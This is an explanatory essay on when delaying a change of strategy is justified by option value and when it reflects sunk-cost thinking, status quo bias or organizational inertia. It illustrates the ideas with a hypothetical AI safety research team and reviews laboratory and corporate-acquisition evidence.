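# Reasoned waiting, inertia and sunk costs in AI safety strategy

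## The value of waiting and the other reasons organizations stay put

Reasoned waiting means delaying a change of strategy because information that could alter the choice is on its way. Organizations also delay for worse reasons, either because the change is uncomfortable or because it would look like admitting a mistake. Economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1970s, mostly in investment decisions, while psychologists and sociologists have studied why people and institutions stick with what they have. Delays for good and bad reasons look the same while they last, because in both cases the organization carries on as before and explains that it is too early to decide.

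The problem matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Teams there often form around a research agenda, a line of work based on one idea for making AI systems safe, and it can take years to find out whether the idea works.

Suppose such a team has spent three years on programme A. A rival, programme B, now looks slightly better on average, though nobody knows yet whether it will work. Switching would mean retraining people, dropping half-built tools and explaining the change to funders. Some of the team want to switch now, but the lead wants to wait a year. The lead may well be right, depending on what the team would gain by waiting.

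### When waiting has value

The option value of waiting is what the team gains by keeping the choice open until information arrives that could change it. The gain exists only if the uncertainty will shrink during the wait, the choice will still be available afterward, and the move is hard to undo. Zhao's *Real Options and Environmental Economics* gives the same conditions, though it counts uncertainty and learning separately, and adds that the alternatives to investing now include investing later as well as never investing.

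It matters that the move is hard to undo because a team that could go to B and come back without loss could simply try B and see. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) uses the example of a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always build the canal next year, but it cannot undo the decision to build, because the ecology would not recover. It should therefore go ahead only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, not just barely.

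### A worked example

Suppose the team has five years and we measure its work in arbitrary units of useful results. Programme A yields 10 units a year for certain. Programme B yields either 16 or 6 units a year, with equal probability. The team loses 4 units each time it switches programmes, in either direction. It can learn B's true yield in one year, either by running a test while the staff stay on A or by working on B itself. Units count the same whichever year they are produced.

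| Plan | B yields 16 or 6 | B yields 24 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with A for all five years | 50 | 50 |
| Switch to B now | 57 | 77 |
| Stay on A for a year, run the test, then choose | 60 | 76 |
| Stay on A for a year with no test, then switch | 54 | 70 |

In the middle column, a team that switches now loses 4 units in switching and gets 11 on average in its first year. If B turns out well, the team gets 16 a year for the other four years, or 64. If B turns out badly, the team does best to return to A, which yields 40 over those four years, minus 4 for switching back, or 36. The expected total is −4 + 11 + ½(64) + ½(36) = 57.

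A team that runs the test gets 10 units from A in the first year. If the result is good, it switches and gets 64 − 4 = 60. If the result is bad, it stays and gets 40. Its expected total is 10 + ½(60) + ½(40) = 60, which is 3 units more than it would get by moving at once. Waiting loses 1 unit in the first year, when B would have averaged 11 against A's 10, but it avoids a switch to B and back, which would have used up 8 units half the time. The test is therefore worth running if it uses up no more than 3 units. If switching used up nothing, waiting would have no such savings, and moving now would yield 63 units against 62 for waiting.

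Without the test, the team spends the year on A, learns nothing, and then faces the same gamble with less time to benefit if it succeeds. That plan is worth 54, less than moving today. Waiting a year is the best plan in the column only if the team runs the test during that year.

Waiting can also be the wrong choice when the test is available. If B's good yield is 24, a first year on B averages 15 units, and waiting gives up 5 units to save 4. Switching now comes out ahead, 77 units to 76. The best choice also depends on the chance that B works. With the original yields of 16 and 6, switching now beats staying for good once that chance passes about 32%, but it beats waiting for the test only once the chance passes two thirds. Between those figures, team members who favor B can correctly show that it is the better bet, and the lead is still right to wait for the test.

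Past spending on A does not enter the calculation, whether the team has put in three years or ten. It is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Past work counts only through what it left behind. If the team's tools and skills make A yield 10 a year instead of 7, the 10 already includes them. The 4 units count in full because they are a switching cost, the future cost of moving from one strategy to another or back again.

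### How much better the alternative has to be

McDonald and Siegel worked out a general version, which a journal published in 1986 and which became a starting point for much of the later theory. A firm may at any moment pay a fixed sum I for a project worth V. The firm knows what V is today, but V fluctuates at random from then on, in the way that finance theorists assume for share prices. Once the firm has paid, it cannot get the money back. The textbook rule is to invest as soon as V exceeds I. McDonald and Siegel showed that the firm should instead hold off until

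V / I ≥ b / (b − 1),

where

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² ).

The discount rate is r, and σ is the volatility of V, meaning its typical yearly percentage swing. The payout rate, δ, is what the firm loses each year by not yet owning the project, as a share of V. If δ is positive, b is greater than 1, and so is the required ratio.

If the discount rate and the payout rate are both 4% and volatility is 20%, roughly that of the stock market, then r − δ is zero, σ² is 0.04, and b = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The ratio is then 2, so the project has to be worth twice its cost before the firm should commit. Starting a project worth exactly its cost would bring no profit today, but the right to start it later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. Higher volatility raises the ratio, and a higher payout rate lowers it. At a payout rate of 8%, with the rest unchanged, the ratio drops to about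 1.4.

No research team knows its own σ, so the formula shows the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. It also assumes that V changes every day whether or not the firm acts, so the firm can learn just by watching. That assumption suits an oil field better than a laboratory. A safety team that waits for evidence about B may be waiting for evidence that nobody is producing, in which case it belongs in the bottom row of the table.

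### Two thresholds and the space between them

So far the team has only considered moving in one direction. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit modelled a firm that pays a fixed cost to enter a market and another to leave it. The firm enters only when the price is well above its full cost, since the price may fall again, and leaves only when the price is well below its running cost, since the price may recover. Between those two thresholds it stays where it is, whether in the market or out of it.

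The zone of inaction is the range of evidence over which it is best to keep the current strategy, whichever one that is. In the team's example, there is a small zone even with no uncertainty left. With four years to go, a team on A should move only if B yields more than 11 a year, because the gain has to cover a switching cost of 4. A team already on B should go back only if B yields less than 9. If everyone agrees that B yields 10.5, two teams with the same evidence and goals can both be right to stay on different programmes. Uncertainty about future yields widens the zone.

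Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, used the value of waiting to explain why firms hold back from investing long after prices have risen above their costs, and why they run at a loss for long periods before closing. He concluded that "a great deal of inertia is optimal" when the future is uncertain.

A safety team that would rather not move can't simply rely on Dixit's result to justify staying, because option reasoning can also favour abandoning research early. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a research project with unpredictable results, where the firm faced technical as well as economic uncertainty. The threshold for starting was high, as in Dixit's model, but the threshold for quitting could be high too, so the firm sometimes dropped research that still had a positive expected profit.

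### Other causes of the same inaction

In the first year of the example, the right choice is to stay on A and run the test. A team with no interest in B's prospects might do the same, perhaps running the test to please a funder. A team could lack that interest for several reasons.

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with something because of what has already been spent on it, when only future costs and benefits should count. The team commits it by reasoning that leaving now would waste three years, which counts past spending in favor of A when it should count for neither option. Escalation of commitment is a related but more active behavior, in which people put more resources into a course of action after bad news about it. Organizations are at risk as well as individuals. There is evidence from corporate acquisitions that the price a firm has already paid can affect what it does next.

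Status quo bias is preferring the current arrangement because it is current. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for it with 486 students, mostly first-year business majors. In one problem, students imagined that they had inherited money and had to choose an investment. Some saw a neutral list of options. Others read that the money was already in one of those options and that the cost of moving it was insignificant. Across the problems, an option that would have drawn half the choices on a neutral list drew about 59% when it was the existing arrangement, and less popular options gained more.

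The students had no money at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected it to be stronger in real life, where people have a history with the existing option, their colleagues know about it, and someone has to notice that there is a decision to make. A safety team may renew its annual plan without noticing that it could choose a different one.

Identity attachment is reluctance to drop a research agenda because one's reputation, skills or sense of self depend on it. It can occur without any mistake about sunk costs. A researcher known for programme A may agree that the three years are gone and still read each disappointing result as a reason to try a better version of A. Some of this attachment reflects a real difficulty, because switching to B takes more time and effort when the researcher's existing skills are useless there. It is hard to tell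 that difficulty from reluctance, particularly for the person who feels both.

Organizational inertia is slowness to change that comes from routines, staffing, funding and internal politics rather than from one person's bias. Everyone on the team may privately favour B while the job descriptions, grant reports and weekly meetings are all built around A. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the best-known account of this "structural inertia" in 1984. They argued that organizations survive by being reliable and by being able to account for what they do. Both depend on routines that reproduce the same structure from day to day, and those routines also make the organization hard to change, so on this view inertia is partly a by-product of something useful. They also treated inertia as relative, comparing how fast an organization can reorganize with how fast its surroundings change.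 A pace of change that would do for a university department may be far too slow in a field where the systems under study are replaced every few months.

Private incentives can lead people to delay without making any error, because the person who decides benefits from waiting while the organization is worse off. Perhaps the head of programme A would lose staff if the organization changed course, or the grant for A has two years left and a director would rather leave the awkward conversation to a successor. People also tend to notice a change that goes wrong more than one that was never made, which gives even conscientious decision-makers a reason to delay.

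All of these can act like an inflated switching cost. After a good test result, four years on B bring 64 units against 40 on A, so moving is worthwhile if the switching cost is below 24. A team that correctly puts the cost at 4 will move, while one whose pride or politics make it feel like 30 will stay on A and will probably call the test encouraging but inconclusive. Throughout the first year, however, both teams made the same correct choice.

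Asking people why they stay put reveals little, because few can separate their good reasons from the others. Samuelson and Zeckhauser include "simple rationalization" among the reasons people keep what they have, alongside habit and group pressure. They also list sensible reasons. Analysis takes effort, for example, and someone who has forgotten why they chose an option may reasonably assume they had a good reason and stick with it.

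### The five checks

It is easier to examine the terms of the wait than the minds of those who are waiting. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Will named information arrive by a date, and could it change the choice?
2. Has anyone estimated the cost of delay?
3. Does the option survive the wait?
4. Would a newcomer with no history choose the same?
5. When the trigger came, did the organization act?

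A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that commits the organization to act.

A test of B is worth waiting for only if some result would make the team switch from A. The timing of the result also matters, and organizations tend to forget this. Stokey (2016), in *Wait and See*, studied firms that do not know what a future tax rate will be, and found that it is rational for them to delay irreversible projects if the uncertainty is likely to end fairly soon. A team that says "we need more evidence" has named neither the evidence nor the date. Management scholars still dispute whether open-ended options of this kind discipline managers or excuse them. Some evidence comes only from doing the work, and in that case it is sensible to put a few people on B.

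A rough estimate of the loss from delay is enough. In the example, changing it from 1 unit a year to 5 reversed the answer. Teams usually have a list of what could go wrong if they move, but far fewer have estimated what they would lose by spending another year on A, so they can't weigh the two against each other. A high estimate does not by itself justify moving. McDonald and Siegel found that even when a project's value is likely to fall by 25% over the coming year, it can be right to wait until the value exceeds the cost by as much as 20%.

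An option can also disappear while an organization holds it. McDonald and Siegel considered a project whose value might drop to zero at any time, for example because a rival brings out something better. This chance affects the decision in the same way as an increase in the discount rate. In the earlier case, where the project had to be worth twice its cost, an 8% chance each year that the opportunity vanishes raises b to 3 and lowers the required ratio of value to cost to 1.5. At 20% a year, b is 4 and the ratio is 1.33. For a safety team, the opportunity might be a hire who will take another job, or access to a model that a developer will withdraw. Delay may even do lasting damage. Zhao points to work on climate policy in which both the spending on cutting emissions and the harm from warming are irreversible, so the right timing depends on how likely and how costly each is.

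It is harder to notice when an option loses its value gradually. The team loses 3 units for each year it waits without testing, so moving now is worth 57, moving after one year 54, and moving after two years 51. After three idle years, only two years remain, and switching is worth 18 while staying is worth 20. The team should then stay on A, and a lead who was wrong to stay for three years can now correctly calculate that staying is better.

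Harvard's employee health insurance provides a real-world example of the question about a newcomer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that 9.8% of those who enrolled in 1986 chose the university's long-standing Blue Cross Blue Shield plan, compared with 31.0% of everyone else. Existing staff could change plans each year, but fewer than 4% did so in that year or the next. This is strong evidence that past choices affect current ones, though not all of the effect is bias. The old plan let members choose their own doctors, and someone who has seen the same doctor for fifteen years has more to lose by leaving the plan than a new employee does.

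A fair version of the question has to allow for that by imagining a newcomer who takes over the team tomorrow, with its staff and tools, and who would still lose the full 4 units by switching but has no papers to defend. A newcomer who could start from nothing would choose B at 10.5 units a year over A at 10, and that comparison would wrongly suggest that a team inside its zone of inaction is clinging to the past.

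In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a more exact tool for the same job. They wrote about opposition to enhancing human intelligence, but the test works on any quantity that can go up or down. If people think that raising it would make things worse and that lowering it would not make things better, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one, and it is up to them to explain why. Only a few of the possible levels can be best, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were among them. For example, if eight of the team's ten researchers work on A, someone who resists moving to seven should be able to explain why nine would be worse too.

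Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep things as they are. The burdens of changing may outweigh the benefits, and leaving things alone can be prudent when the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Clarke (2016) argues that they missed another way to meet the challenge of their reversal test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

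To deal with transition costs, Bostrom and Ord added a double version of their reversal test. Suppose the two researchers on B are about to leave, and the team would move two people over from A to keep B alive. Later the leavers come back, so B has four people. Would the team now send the two transfers back to A? If not, Bostrom and Ord would see a strong case for having four people on B today, with nobody leaving. That conclusion is too strong for a research team, because the two transfers have already retrained by the time of the second question, and sending them back would bring new switching costs. A refusal may show only that the team is inside its zone of inaction, where it is best to stay put after a forced move even if the move would not have been worth making by choice. The simple test, with switching costs allowed as an answer, is safer.

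Unlike the others, the last check concerns conduct, and nobody can apply it until the wait is over. In Stokey's model, reasoned waiting ends in a temporary surge of investment, as firms that were waiting to learn the tax rate take up their shelved projects. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a different pattern when they asked students to run a regional airline and lease its aircraft for two successive years, with no charge for changing the lease. Of 28 students who received a good economic forecast and then a bad one, 57% leased the large fleet for the bad year. Of 23 who received the bad forecast first, 43% did. The groups were small and the gap could be chance, but it is consistent with some students keeping a large fleet because they had started with one, even though they had new information and could switch for free.

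An organization may have good reasons not to act on its own trigger. It may have learned something new since setting the trigger, or found that the observation it chose measures the wrong thing. It should then be able to say what it learned and when, and to set a new trigger with a date. If it postpones the decision this way every year, outsiders can reasonably stop believing the dates.

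## Laboratory experiments in which the right time to act is known

When an organization delays a change, nobody can say afterwards exactly how much of the delay was justified, because nobody knows what the best moment would have been. Experimenters can avoid this problem by designing a game with fixed odds and payments. They can then calculate the best moment to invest or quit, using the same reasoning as in the team's example, and compare it with the moment people chose. Option value cannot explain any waiting beyond the best moment.

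### Selling a project that is losing value

Sandri, Schade and colleagues (2010), in *Holding on for too long?*, studied decisions to close down a project and sell it off. Most participants seemed to understand that waiting has value, but they kept a losing project for longer than that value justified. Entrepreneurs and non-entrepreneurs behaved similarly.

Musshoff, Odening and colleagues (2013), in *Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, used the same design with 63 farmers recruited through the alumni networks of German universities. Each farmer began with a project that paid 1,000 points. In every later period the payment was equally likely to rise or fall by a fixed step, which was 200 points for 33 of the farmers and 500 for the other 30. A farmer could sell the project for 11,000 points at any time, could not buy it back, and had to sell by period 10. Interest was 10% a period. Each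 farmer played 20 times.

In the version with small steps, a farmer who doesn't mind risk should keep the project at first and sell as soon as the payment drops to 800. The payment may climb well above the 1,100 points a period that 11,000 points earn in interest, and if it falls the farmer can still get 11,000. A farmer who only compared that interest with the project's average payment of 1,000 would sell at once, because the comparison leaves out the option to sell later. Working backward from the last period gives the best strategy an average value of about 12,370 points, against 12,000 for selling at once and about 11,390 for keeping the project to the end.

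Musshoff and colleagues also measured each farmer's attitude to risk with a separate set of lottery choices, and adjusted the best time to sell to match. The table gives the average period of sale.

| | Steps of 200 | Steps of 500 | All farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing averages only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Allowing for the option to sell later | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| What the farmers did | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

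The farmers sold 1.8 periods too late on average, but most of their waiting was justified. An observer who ignored the value of being able to sell later would have called nearly all the waiting a mistake.

The farmers' timing also varied a good deal around the average. They sold too late in 52% of the games, too early in 22%, and at the right time in 26%. For about three quarters of the farmers, the standard deviation of the error between games was three periods or more. Musshoff and colleagues concluded that the same person may sell too late in one game and too early in another.

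They suggested possible causes for the delay, including the sunk-cost fallacy, status quo bias and an attachment to farming that might affect people even in an abstract game. The experiment could not distinguish between these. The sunk-cost fallacy seems unlikely, since the farmers had paid nothing for the project. Attachment to farming can't fully explain the delay either, because Sandri and colleagues found a similar delay among non-farmers. A simpler possibility is that the farmers used a rule of thumb. When Musshoff and colleagues applied the rule "sell after two falls in a row" to the same games, its errors had a similar average and spread to the farmers' errors.

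The incentive to get the timing right was also weak. In the version with small steps, a player who keeps the project for one extra period after an early fall to 800 loses only about 150 points on average. Just one of the 63 farmers would receive real money for the game, between 300 and 1,000 euros depending on the score. The farmers were young and well educated, with an average age of 30. So the experiment is better evidence that people overshoot than of how far a manager would overshoot with a career at stake.

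Researchers have had less success predicting who will hold on longer. Musshoff and colleagues found that more risk-averse farmers sold earlier, but risk attitude, step size, age and gender together explained only about 11% of the variation in selling times. Schade and Snir's *A lab test on the decision not to decide* reports that decision-making style and risk aversion both help predict how long people wait. A more recent thesis, *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?*, describes an online experiment in which 422 adults, some of them entrepreneurs, earned real rewards for deciding when to close a failing business. Its results challenge the view that risk attitudes and optimism explain when people quit.

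### Investing too early

People make the opposite mistake when deciding whether to start. In *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009), participants chose when to pay a fixed cost for a project whose value moved at random. The best policy, as in McDonald and Siegel's rule, was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin, which differed between conditions.

In the 2007 version of Oprea and colleagues' paper, 69 people each played 80 rounds. They invested at close to the right value when the best margin was small and too early when it was medium or large, although they did hold out for more in the conditions where they should have. By the last 20 rounds, their choices had moved close to the best policy.

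Both groups spent more time in the project than was best, since one entered too soon and the other left too late. Status quo bias can't explain both results, because it should make people slow to invest as well as slow to sell. The comparison is loose, because Oprea's participants had 80 rounds in which to improve, while Musshoff and colleagues withheld payoff results after a trial round to limit learning.

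A safety team that changes its research agenda has to leave one project and enter another. If people tend to enter too early and leave too late, the team might stay too long with programme A because it is attached to it, or switch too soon to programme B because it is excited about it and doesn't wait for test results. The experiments don't show which tendency would be stronger, because nobody in them had to give up one project to start another.

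### Buying too much information, or too little

In these games new information arrived by itself, but a safety team often has to spend money or time to get it. In *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019), participants chose between options of uncertain value, either at once or after waiting to gather more information. They gathered too much information when it was costly and too little when it was cheap. These mistakes lost them 10% to 25% of what they could have earned.

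In the team's example, the test is worth up to 3 units. If teams followed the pattern that Descamps and colleagues found, some would run it at a cost of 5 units and others would skip it at a cost of 1. Both errors would be expected from people who give too little weight to the cost, which is a further reason to carry out the second of the five checks and estimate the cost of delay. The finding also means that a long wait for evidence need not come from attachment to the old programme, since people with no history also overpay for information.

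### Money already spent

Much of the popular case for the sunk-cost fallacy comes from questionnaires. A typical one asks people to imagine that they have bought a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another, that they expect to enjoy the cheaper trip more, and that both trips fall on the same weekend. The ticket prices should not affect which trip they choose.

Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, tested for the sunk cost fallacy with real payments. Participants made a first investment to start a project, then chose either to stop or to put in more money and finish it. The experimenters set the size of the first investment and varied how far the participant was responsible for it (described in an earlier version, *Still in search of the sunk cost bias*). People who had put in more were less likely to continue, the opposite of the sunk cost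 fallacy, and the effect was robust. When Negrini and colleagues gave people hypothetical scenarios, they found the usual sunk-cost effect.

They offered two explanations. One is that people are risk averse and judge each gamble without regard to their wider wealth, so someone who has just spent a lot feels poorer and is warier of risking more. The other is loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Under either explanation, participants let past spending affect a decision about the future, which made them quit too easily.

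This result doesn't rule out the sunk-cost fallacy, because participants made a short series of decisions in private and didn't have to justify a wasted first payment to anyone. A research director's decisions have real consequences, as in the paid experiment, but the money usually belongs to a funder, and stopping may look like an admission of failure. The director may therefore behave more like the people who answered the questionnaires. Still, heavy past spending on a programme doesn't necessarily make an organization biased towards keeping it.

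### Tossing a coin over a hard decision

The experiments described so far used invented games, but Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021) studied real decisions. Because nobody can calculate the best choice in such decisions, Levitt invited people who could not make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on his website. Their questions ranged from divorce to hair color, according to *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

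People who made a change were substantially happier months later, but perhaps happier people are more willing to make changes. The coin toss avoids this problem because its result was random. On important decisions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change. Six months later, they were also happier and more satisfied with their decision than people whose coin came up against it. Levitt suggested that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

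People willing to let a coin decide presumably see the two options as about equal. If they judged their options correctly on average, the result of the toss should not have affected how well they did. But those whom the coin pushed towards change did better, so participants had probably been demanding too much of the alternative before they would switch.

That inference applies only to people who were already torn. The volunteers had found the website, had a decision on their minds and were willing to toss a coin over it. People who were content with their jobs had no reason to take part, so the study does not justify telling them to resign. In terms of the earlier model, it provides evidence mainly about people at the edge of the zone of inaction, not those in the middle.

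Participants also reported their own outcomes. People who have just left a job or a partner have a motive to believe they were right to leave, and the coin toss does not correct for this, because it put more such people in one group. People whose change went badly may also have been less likely to answer a survey six months later. Six months is a short time to judge such a decision, and the survey does not measure the value of still being able to leave later. For an evenly divided research team, the study is a modest reason to lean towards change, as long as the team could not easily get better evidence by waiting.

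### Why organizations get little practice

Participants in these experiments sell too late, invest too early, and buy sometimes too much information and sometimes too little, so the results don't support a general presumption that people who delay are biased. An outsider who sees a safety team stay with its programme for another year can't infer from this research that the team has waited too long.

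The most hopeful finding for organizations is that people improve with practice, but the conditions for improvement are hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. Oprea's participants came close to the best policy only after about 60 rounds. An organization that reconsidered its strategy once a year would need 60 years for as much practice, and by then different people would be making the decisions. Its circumstances would also change from year to year, whereas the rules of the laboratory game stayed the same.

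Feedback is even scarcer. A team that drops programme A will probably never learn what A would have produced in the next three years, and a team that stays doesn't find out what it missed on B, so either can go on believing it chose well. In the laboratory, the experimenter can calculate the best choice even when the player can't, and so can tell a mistake from bad luck. A safety team's new programme may fail even though switching was the right choice.

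Players in the farmers' game also knew the odds, whereas a research team has to estimate them. A team may stay with A too long because it overestimates A's chances, even if it isn't reluctant to move. Practice on smaller decisions might help with that. If a team recorded each quarter how likely it thought each project was to succeed, and checked the results a few months later, it would at least learn whether its estimates run high. This wouldn't give it practice at explaining a change of course to funders or asking colleagues to give up their work, and players in these games had to do neither.

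## Corporate acquisitions: does the price already paid decide what is kept?

Chief executives, unlike the players in laboratory games, answer to a board and to shareholders. The price their firm pays for a business is often public, as is the date of any later sale. If sunk costs affect the decision to sell, firms should be slower to sell the businesses that cost them more.

### Why past spending and persistence go together anyway

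That pattern would not show bias. A firm that pays a lot for a business probably expects a lot from it, and may know something that justifies the price. It may also have built up useful skills and equipment since, as the safety team did on programme A.

Setting prices at random wouldn't isolate the effect of sunk costs. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, imagines shops that charge different, randomly chosen prices for the same product. People who buy it at the expensive shop have sunk more money into it, but on average they also wanted it more than people who would buy it only at a lower price, and they might use it more for that reason alone.

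*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a review of the evidence, reproduces a passage in which McAfee and colleagues argue that the amount already spent can also indicate a project's prospects. A project that has absorbed a lot of money may be close to completion, or it may be harder than expected. Past spending is irrelevant only when the chance of success in the next period stays the same however long the firm has been trying.

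The way researchers count cases can mislead them, because people who care least about a project drop out early and those who remain after a long investment are unusually keen. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) used this kind of attrition bias in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* to challenge an earlier report that humans, mice and rats all commit the sunk-cost fallacy. Someone who studied ten-year-old research programmes would face the same bias, because the sceptics would have left years before.

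A well-known study of professional basketball had several of these difficulties. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. An early pick is a larger investment, because the team gives up the chance to choose someone else and pays a higher salary. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that early picks got more playing time and stayed in the league longer, even after allowing for how well they played. But a team may have had good reason to expect an early pick to improve, and it takes time to find out that he won't.

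Camerer and Weber (1999), in *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment*, tested several rational explanations on the NBA data. The effect remained, but it was smaller and shorter-lived. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a later study that used salary instead of draft order, since people may forget a player's draft number but his salary matters every season. When two players performed equally well, the better-paid one played slightly more. The old objection still applies, because a team's opinion of a player helps determine his salary.

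### A price that changes after the deal

To separate bias from good judgment, a researcher needs a change in the amount spent that is unrelated to what the buyer knew and does not alter what the buyer gets. Guenzel found one in mergers where the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose a firm agrees to pay a million shares when they trade at $50, so the price is $50 million. Deals take about three and a half months to complete on average. If a rising stock market lifts the shares to $55 in that time, the price becomes $55 million, but the firm gets the same business and has as much cash as before.

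The buyer's own share price might also move because investors like or dislike the deal, so Guenzel used only the movement of the market as a whole. The change in cost is

ΔC = ΔR × s × D / M,

where ΔR is the unexpected market return between signing and completion, adjusted for how strongly the buyer's industry usually moves with the market. The share of the price that the buyer pays in stock is s, D is the price at signing, and M is the buyer's market value before the deal. ΔC is therefore the accidental change in price as a fraction of what the buyer is worth.

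In Guenzel's model, X is how much more the business is worth to its owner than to another firm. An unbiased manager sells when X is below zero, whatever the purchase price. A manager who dislikes giving up something expensive sells only when X is below −κC, where C is the total price and κ is the weight the manager gives to each dollar of it. If κ is 0.05, a manager who paid $50 million keeps the business until the shortfall exceeds $2.5 million, and one who paid $55 million keeps it until the shortfall exceeds $2.75 million. So the accidental part of the price should predict sales if managers are biased, but not otherwise.

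Guenzel searched news reports and company filings for businesses that publicly traded American firms had bought with stock since 1980 and later sold in full. The search produced 279 usable cases in which the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of shares. Guenzel matched each to a similar acquisition that the buyer had not sold, for a total of 558 deals and 4,461 yearly observations. The median deal was worth $99 million.

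The main analysis estimates, for each year after an acquisition, the rate at which buyers that still own the business sell it. It compares deals from the same calendar year and controls for industry, the sizes of the deal and the buyer, and investors' reaction to the announcement. Some versions also control for the buyer's recent share performance and for trouble in the acquired business's industry.

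Firms whose acquisitions had become more expensive by accident were slower to sell them. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of cost changes lowered the rate of sale by 8% to 9%. The difference between those percentiles was 1.28% of the buyer's market value, or about $8 million for the median buyer, which was worth $626 million.

A rising market might affect later sales in other ways, such as by improving business conditions. To check this, Guenzel repeated the calculation with market movements from the three months after completion, when the price could no longer change. These hypothetical cost changes had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to make an effect as large as that of the real changes unlikely. Guenzel also checked deals that fixed the price in dollars and let the number of shares vary. The hypothetical changes had no detectable effect there either,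 but the 91 such deals were too few to rule out an effect of the same size.

Firms could also have walked away when the price rose, leaving only the most hopeful buyers in the sample. About a tenth of stock deals fall through, but rarely after the market has gone up. The estimate held steady when Guenzel removed the deals most likely to fail.

The effect on timing was modest. Guenzel estimated that, without the price change, firms would have sold the businesses that had become more expensive an average of 87 days sooner, with a median of 38 days, while half of all the sales came more than three years after the purchase. Over the period of delay, the owners' shares did 3.9% worse than their industry on average. Guenzel treats this as only suggestive, because poor performance may itself prompt a sale, and a firm can't sell until it has agreed terms with a buyer.

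Current conditions affected firms' decisions to sell much more than the price already paid did. Trouble in the acquired business's industry raised the rate of sale by close to 50%. The price paid affects when firms sell a business, but it is far from deciding what they keep. However, Guenzel could only measure the effect of a small accidental change in the price, and the full price might matter more.

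### When someone else takes over

If the delay comes from the manager's own reluctance, it should shrink when a successor arrives. Guenzel tested this on businesses that firms eventually sold, 43% of which were sold while the chief executive who had bought them was still in office. The table shows how much the same rise in cost lowered the rate of sale in different groups. The comparison of finances covers the whole sample, and the comparison by size covers only the years when the original buyer was in charge.

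| Comparison | Stronger effect | Weaker effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 13% under the one who bought the business | 7% under a successor |
| Finances | 13% where money was easier to obtain | 6% where money was tight |
| Size of firm | 13% at smaller firms | 10% at larger firms |

The effect roughly halved under a successor, but both estimates are imprecise and their margins of error overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. The remaining 7% is barely distinguishable from zero. If it is real, one possible reason is that directors who approved the purchase were still on the board.

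New chief executives were also quicker to sell, whatever had happened to the price. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a new chief executive may have different information, or the board may have hired one to change strategy. Neither possibility explains why chance stock market movements mattered more to the chief executive who was in charge at the time.

Banks provide a similar test, because they must decide when to admit that a loan has gone bad. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) studied 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans, but loan losses did not predict departures. This suggests that the old managers had been slow to give up on their own loans.

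Departures are not random, though. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (*Credit and Punishment*, 2017) followed nearly 1,500 Wall Street bankers from 1994 to 2014 and found that they were more likely to leave after a default or similar bad news in their loan portfolios. This gives bankers a career reason to hide bad loans. Directors of the California banks might also have replaced managers over problems that had not yet reached the accounts, in which case the write-offs would have happened no matter who took over.

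*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this difficulty by using Indian banks, where chief executives left because they reached retirement age, not because of the bank's results. Their successors still set aside more for future bad loans and cut lending. The banks' share prices then fell. The paper rules out "ever-greening", lending more to struggling borrowers to keep old loans from going bad, as an explanation. So a change of leader can change policy without a crisis, but this doesn't show that the previous leader was wrong. The successor may have been too cautious, or may have wanted to take the losses early so that later results would look better.

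### Reasons to persist that are not mistakes

Some scholars think critics are too quick to see a sunk cost fallacy. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, argue that managers are right to consider sunk costs before leaving an industry. Their reasoning is the same as in Dixit's model, where a firm tolerates losses partly because it would have to pay for entry again if it returned later. Past spending is useful only as an estimate of that future cost.

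O'Brien and Folta tested the idea on public corporations that left whole lines of business. Uncertainty made firms less likely to leave, but only where the sunk costs of entering and leaving were sizeable. The effect was strongest in industries that depend on technology, where firms invest in knowledge that they can't easily sell. Option value predicts this combination, whereas the sunk-cost fallacy should make people cling to past investments in stable industries as well. O'Brien and Folta also mention earlier work on North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997, in which an options model explained openings and closings better than a standard calculation of expected profit.

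Guenzel's result is evidence against the view that a bias so small and erratic in laboratory experiments is unlikely to survive in decisions that firms make with such care. A market movement after signing does not change the cost of re-entering the business or give the firm any information about it, so neither option value nor learning explains why the firm should delay a sale. The same firm could still delay for both kinds of reason. It might keep a struggling business for two years because conditions could improve, and then for another month because it had paid so much.

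Managers may also persist because other people admire persistence. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that participants rated decision makers who put in more money after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. The ratings reversed when there had been no earlier investment. The pattern held with real money at stake. Persistence can therefore be sensible for the manager even when it harms the organization.

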